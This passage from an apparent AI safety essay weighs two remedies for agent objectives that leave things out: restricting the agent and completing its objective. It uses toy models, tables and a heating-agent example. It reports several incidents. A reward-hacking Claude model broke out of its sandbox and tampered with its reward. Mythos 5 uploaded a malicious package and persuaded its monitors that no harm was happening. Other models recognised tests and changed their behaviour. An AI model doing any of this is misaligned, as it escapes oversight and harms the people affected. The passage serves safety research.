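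Designers may use language models to check both remedies, asking one model what their objective omits and another what their agent could affect by some route they have overlooked. But different models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three models by different developers on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training didn't lower the figure. Forecasting is a different task from listing forgotten variables, but the result is a reason not to treat the second model as an independent check.

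The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI systems that write, defend and test software, where a flaw in a blind spot they share can get past all three. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common.

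Combining safeguards of different kinds seems to work better than combining similar ones. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards on 1,119 labelled agent actions, with no attacker adapting to them. Fixed rules plus one language model were equivalent to about two independent safeguards, while two language models were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4. By the same reasoning, owners who have already consulted a language model would probably learn more from the building plans or the caretaker than from another model.

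### A proof that the combination reaches the best state

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each remedy can improve on the starting state, but neither is guaranteed to reach the best state. Their Proposition 5 shows that the two together can reach it. At each step, the human finds the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and puts only those two in the proxy. The agent increases the proxy's value while holding every other attribute fixed. Then the human ranks the attributes again and chooses a new pair.

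The agent can gain by moving resources from the less sensitive attribute to the more sensitive one, and because nothing else changes, no loss elsewhere offsets the gain. The process stops only when all attributes are equally sensitive and no resources are left over. If returns diminish and the resources needed to raise an attribute further don't fall as it rises, no other feasible state is better.

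In the running example with a weight of 1 on community well-being, D, this takes four steps:

| Attributes in the proxy | State (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| A and D | (5.48, 2, 6, 5.48) | 18.95 |
| B and C | (5.48, 4.47, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.90 |
| A and B | (5, 5, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.95 |
| C and D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The human never has to describe more than two attributes at a time, but she has to rank all four at every step. Designers who have never thought of D can rank only A, B and C, and what happens next depends on whether the restriction covers D anyway.

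If it does, D stays at 6, and repeated revision brings the other three to 4.62 each. With a weight of 1 on D, that state is worth 19.86, almost the maximum. With a weight of 3, it is worth 31.86, up from 28 at the start but below the maximum of 34.64. The designers have made users better off, though they never learn that D should have had a larger share.

If the restriction covers only the attributes the designers can name, the result is no better than adding C to the proxy with no restriction. D falls to 0, and utility ends at 17.32 at either weight. So in this example, being unable to rank D lowers utility by at most 2.78 points, but if the restriction also leaves D out, utility can end 10.68 points below where it started.

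The combination therefore looks promising if designers can hold fixed what they can't name. The proposition assumes that they can and that the agent is efficient. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the assumptions behind each remedy are hard to put into practice.

### Restricting first and loosening later

Designers could also use the remedies in sequence. They would start with tight restrictions, find out what the objective omits while mistakes are still small, add what is missing, and only then loosen the restrictions.

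In the running example, suppose that D, community well-being, has a weight of 3 and that users start to complain once it falls below 5.4. The designers begin with a distance limit of 2 and raise it by 1 at a time. At a limit of 3, D is about 5.75 and nobody complains. At a limit of 4, D falls to 5.26, users complain, and the designers discover what they left out. True utility is then 30.49, so users are still better off than at the start, when it was 28. Once the designers add D to the objective with the right weight, they can relax the limit and approach the maximum true utility of 34.64. An unrestricted agent would also have pushed D below 5.4, but it would have kept going until true utility fell to 14.14, perhaps before anyone had worked out what the complaints were about.

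Designers can learn almost as much from a small loss as from a large one, and they can recover from the small one. The argument also fits how well each remedy works at different levels of AI capability. Carlsmith considers restriction most promising for earlier systems, and thinks that by the time developers build superintelligent ones, they will probably need a mature science of controlling what AIs are motivated to do. He adds that restricted systems of roughly human ability might help develop that science. On this view, restriction gives designers time to learn enough for completion to work.

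The weakness is that designers who run a tightly restricted agent may never discover the omissions that would matter if it were less restricted. In the example, D doesn't change at any limit below about 2.5, so designers could run the system below that limit for ten years without learning that D exists.

Or suppose the owners of the office building let their agent control one floor for two years, and nothing goes wrong. If each day is an independent trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of harm is about 0.4 per cent a day. But this estimate applies only to that floor. The owners have learned about its draughts and noisy radiators, but not about what could go wrong in the basement. Developers face the same problem. Tests before release do not always predict how systems behave in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding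 capabilities*.

Designers who follow this plan may wait forever if they loosen a limit only after finding an omission, because the limit prevents the harm that would have revealed it. They could instead treat the absence of problems as evidence that loosening the limit is safe, but in the running example that works only because users complain early. With a threshold of 2 instead of 5.4, users would start complaining only after they were worse off than before they had the agent.

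The owners can reduce the risk by treating each addition to what the agent controls as a new deployment. Before connecting the basement fans, they could send someone to inspect the basement. They needn't suspect that anything in particular is missing from the agent's objective, because they know which area the new connection will affect. They could then connect the fans for a few days at a time, check the basement after each trial, and restart their count of trouble-free days. This is much easier than searching the whole building for anything they might value, and they would probably find the archive.

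Some harms appear only at a scale that small trials can't reproduce. Suppose the agent learns to start 50 kilowatts of fans the moment the cheap night rate begins. In one building, this saves money and has no noticeable effect on the electricity grid. If 10,000 buildings use the same agent, they add 500 megawatts of demand at once, which could cut off power to a whole district. An owner who inspected the basement every week would find no sign of this risk.

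## Where research effort should go

Designers who use both remedies still have to decide which one to improve next. Researchers should work on restriction, because designers don't know what they left out of the objective, and a restriction can protect a variable that nobody has named more reliably than an objective can. Engineers can also test a restriction by attacking it, but nobody can test whether an objective is complete.

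Marklund and colleagues come close to this conclusion with their theorems on the information a safe objective needs and on the value of a limited agent. Their argument doesn't cover objectives that judge an agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

### Objections to putting restriction first

Unknown omissions may cause only a small part of the harm from AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, for example, were a familiar kind of harm. But incident records include only harms that somebody has recognized, so they can't establish that unknown omissions are rare.

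Restricting an agent also requires knowing which channels it could use, and even a large effort can miss one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic began a company-wide drive to harden its defenses in April 2026. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But the work on containing and monitoring the company's own agents had not covered evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, where Claude models had reached the real internet.

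OpenAI had a similar experience after it rebuilt its research systems. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited internet access on September 20 through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Testing a boundary gives quick answers, but only about the routes tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the automated testing the company was investing in after the break-in is now running and uses teams of its strongest models. This rigorously tests the boundaries it covers, but it would not reveal that nobody had switched on a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap of this kind that lasted eleven months. During that time, engineers could have tested the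 filters on thousands of dangerous requests without noticing that one group's chats bypassed them.

Even if restriction deserves more effort, it may not need more research. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Checking that a machine is offline requires no new research, and most of the people Anthropic moved to its security effort were product engineers. Bengio and colleagues likewise call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use the methods they already have. A company could sensibly assign most of its engineers to restriction and most of its researchers to other problems.

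### A simple model of the remaining harm

Suppose designers find a fraction f of the omissions and add them to the objective, and restrictions block the harm from a fraction b of the rest. The fraction of omissions that can still lead to harm is

(1 − f)(1 − b).

If f is 0.5 and b is 0.6, this comes to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The table shows what happens if researchers then raise one of the two by 0.1, from this starting point and three others:

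| f | b | Exposed now | After raising f by 0.1 | After raising b by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Each remedy reduces exposure less as the other improves. Raising f by 0.1 reduces exposure by 0.07 when b is 0.3, but by only 0.01 when b is 0.9, because restrictions would have blocked most of the newly found omissions anyway.

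Raising b does more good than raising f by the same amount whenever b is already larger. When b is 0.6 and f is 0.5, for example, adding 0.1 to b closes a quarter of the gap that restriction leaves, whereas adding 0.1 to f closes only a fifth of the gap in the objective. This comparison assumes that each increase of 0.1 takes the same effort, but the last gaps are usually the hardest to close. If researchers could instead halve either gap, the exposed fraction would be 0.10 either way, so they should halve whichever takes less effort.

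The designers can't calculate f because they know how many omissions they have found but not how many there are. Suppose they have found 30 and b is 0.6. If there are 60 in all, f is 0.5 and 12 omissions remain exposed. If there are 300, f is 0.1 and 108 remain exposed. In an experiment on having Claude correct alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledged the related problem that some failures may be so rare or recent that no benchmark exists to measure them.

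This ignorance favours restriction. Finding six more omissions removes about 2.4 from the exposed group, whatever the total, because restrictions already covered the other 3.6. Raising b by 0.1 instead covers another tenth of the omissions the designers haven't found, which is 3 if the total is 60 and 27 if it is 300. Raising b is the better choice whenever the total is above 54, so the designers only need to judge whether the total exceeds that number, not what it is.

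But b has the same unknown denominator, since it is a fraction of the omissions nobody has found. A boundary that stops 95 per cent of escape attempts in a test doesn't make b equal to 0.95. Designers could roughly estimate b by using the omissions they know about as stand-ins. They would ask engineers who haven't seen the list to draw up the restrictions, then count how many of the 30 variables those restrictions protect. If they protect 18, b is about 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.75.

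Even that estimate will be too high if people who overlook a variable also tend to overlook the channels that lead to it, a case of common-cause failure. Suppose the restrictions protect 60 per cent of the variables the designers know about but only 30 per cent of the ones they don't. The exposed fraction is then 0.35 instead of 0.20, and raising f becomes the better choice, as the second row of the table shows, so designers who relied on the estimate of 0.6 would put their effort into the wrong remedy.

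The model assumes that a variable is safe once somebody has found it, although designers may still give it the wrong weight. It also assumes that all omissions are equally harmful and that improving the objective does not affect how well restrictions hold.

### The case for completion

That last assumption is probably false. Restrictions don't change what an agent is trying to do, and an agent with a bad objective may try harder to get around them. To study this, Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), attack other systems and tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. If better objectives make an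 agent less likely to try to get around its restrictions, then raising f also raises b.

Another language model simulated the results of every action in that experiment, so the cheating model might not behave this way on real systems. Anthropic already knew that the 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment shows why designers should repair known faults in an objective, but not how to find unknown ones.

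There seem to be many faults that a review could find. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and tasks that models could cheat on. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

An agent's aims matter most when a restriction has already failed. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If a boundary failed in one case out of ten, the older model would cause harm in about 8 per cent of cases and the newer ones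 in about 3 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

A model's aims can also weaken the safeguards around it. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the record of the incident, this reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was happening, though they caught the other incidents they were tried on.

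Restrictions also become more burdensome as people give agents broader work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and says that securing its research environments has caused great cost and delay. Lost usefulness may be a bigger burden than computing power. An agent that answers questions about one document loses little if it can't use the internet or read its owners' messages, but an agent that runs a project may need both. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer when nobody knows how to do it. Limiting the agent to strategies people already understood might rule out the cure.

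Restrictions may get weaker as agents get more capable, as Carlsmith argues. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

Completion is still hard to verify, because researchers who improve an agent's aims can measure the result only in situations they have thought to test. Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release checks that Mythos 5 was capable of such behaviour, and it has not found a definite cause in the model's training. It says that its tests now cover these incidents but that other gaps probably remain.

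### Looking for omissions and channels

Research into what designers have missed would help both remedies. If the owners of the office building discover the archive, they can add humidity to the objective, keep the agent away from the fans, or both. If they instead discover that the agent can control the fans, they can disconnect the fans, and they also have a reason to check what is in the basement.

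In the model, a project that raises both f and b by 0.06 lowers the exposed fraction from 0.20 to 0.44 × 0.34 = 0.15. Raising b alone by 0.1 has the same effect. So a search method that improves both remedies can be the best investment overall even if it isn't the best way to improve either one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that none of the company's existing evaluations had captured, which appeared when a few of its staff used a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Finding the failures thus improved both the model and the limits on it. But it required letting the model do enough to fail, so searching for unknown failures conflicts to some extent with restricting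 the model.

Searches of past records carry no such risk. After its first review of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic learned that it had missed some in which models also had internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company can now look for a known kind of channel across hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a scan for web addresses would not find a harm unrelated to the internet.

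Bengio and colleagues want faster and broader searches for risks that developers don't know about. Their priorities include exploratory testing to find these risks before developers release a model. They recommend this in response to suicides and other incidents among vulnerable users, in which chatbots had sometimes encouraged harmful beliefs.

A developer can also assign someone to look for gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers document the safety of every advanced reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.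 The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. However, a dissenter from the same company may share the training team's blind spots.

### What current agendas recommend

Major research agendas include both remedies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries and drew on earlier agendas from companies, academics and government bodies. It grouped research into risk assessment, development and control. The 2026 update adds societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse) because growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention is not enough.

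Bengio and colleagues treat completing an agent's objectives mainly as a problem of specification, and they think specification has fundamental limits. For example, people's preferences can be incomplete or change, and people disagree with one another. For restriction, they identify three properties that together make a system hard to control: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Researchers can limit autonomy with sandboxes, generality with "unlearning" methods that remove a model's knowledge of chosen subjects, and intelligence by using a model that is no more intelligent than the task requires.

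These limits differ in how much designers have to know. Designers have to name a dangerous subject before they can make a model unlearn it. They can choose a less capable model without naming any harm, so that approach is better suited to cases where they don't know what they left out.

A companion report on agents, in the same document, lists ten principles for managing their risks. The first is least privilege, and the others include keeping records, testing agents before deployment and being able to interrupt them. None of the ten is mainly about writing a better objective, so the advice for people who deploy agents today is mostly about restriction and oversight.

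The Singapore documents complement the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and supported by 29 governments. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2026 edition's finding that some systems can recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This weakens one of the arguments for restriction, because an agent that holds back during a test of its boundaries will make them look stronger than they are.

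Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defense against misaligned AI. Better training and oversight help build an aligned model, while monitoring and access control limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The paper identifies four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on the first two. An agent ruining an archive that nobody told it about might count as a mistake, in which case the paper's main proposals were not designed to address it.

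The companies' own plans have a similar structure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes alignment training as the first line of defense in OpenAI's September guidelines, followed by containment and monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The table sorts the technical work roughly by remedy:

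| Agenda | Closest to completion | Closest to restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Specification and validation | Sandboxes, unlearning, less capable models, control |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Oversight and robust training | Monitoring and access control |
| OpenAI | Alignment training | Containment and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Security and safeguards |

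The few figures the companies give, such as Anthropic's 150 engineers and OpenAI's 20 per cent, are mostly for work on restriction. They cover urgent work on known weaknesses, so they are poor evidence of how either company thinks research should be divided over several years. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about the total amount of safety work, because investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace it.

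### When the priority changes

Whether effort should go to restricting an agent or completing its objective depends partly on how soon the agent will start work. Suppose designers have found half of the omissions, and restrictions guard against 60% of the rest. Engineers can raise that 60% to 70% within three months using known methods, but then make no further progress. Researchers who search for omissions can find another 2% of the original total every month. If the agent starts work in three months, the engineers' work leaves 15% of all omissions exposed and the search leaves 18%. If it starts in a year, the engineers' work still leaves 15% exposed, but the search leaves only 10%. The search overtakes after a little over six months, so restriction is the better choice if the agent will start work before then, and completion is better if it will start later.

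The agent's capability can also reverse which improvement is more useful. If a stronger agent finds new ways around its limits and b drops from 0.6 to 0.4, raising f by 0.1 becomes slightly more useful than raising b by 0.1. But the drop also increases the exposed fraction from 0.20 to 0.30, and neither improvement alone brings it back to 0.20. The designers may do better to keep using the weaker agent until their research can offset the drop in b.

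During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model moves towards release and gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. If OpenAI expects to depend on a model's alignment next year, it needs to do the research this year, while it can still rely mostly on sandboxes.

It also matters whether people can undo the harm. If the heating agent makes an office draughty, the staff complain, the owners revise the objective to account for draughts, and nobody has lost much. When harm is visible and reversible, designers can use a looser restriction and learn from experience what the objective is missing. When harm is permanent, as with the records in the archive, they need the restriction in place before they know what it protects.

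Designers can sometimes make harm reversible without knowing what is valuable. A nightly backup of a company's entire computer system preserves even the files everyone has forgotten, provided the agent can't alter the backup. The company could then give an agent more freedom with its files and put more of its effort into improving the objective. The backup would not undo a password leak or bring back users who had left, so an agent that could cause those losses would still need tight limits.
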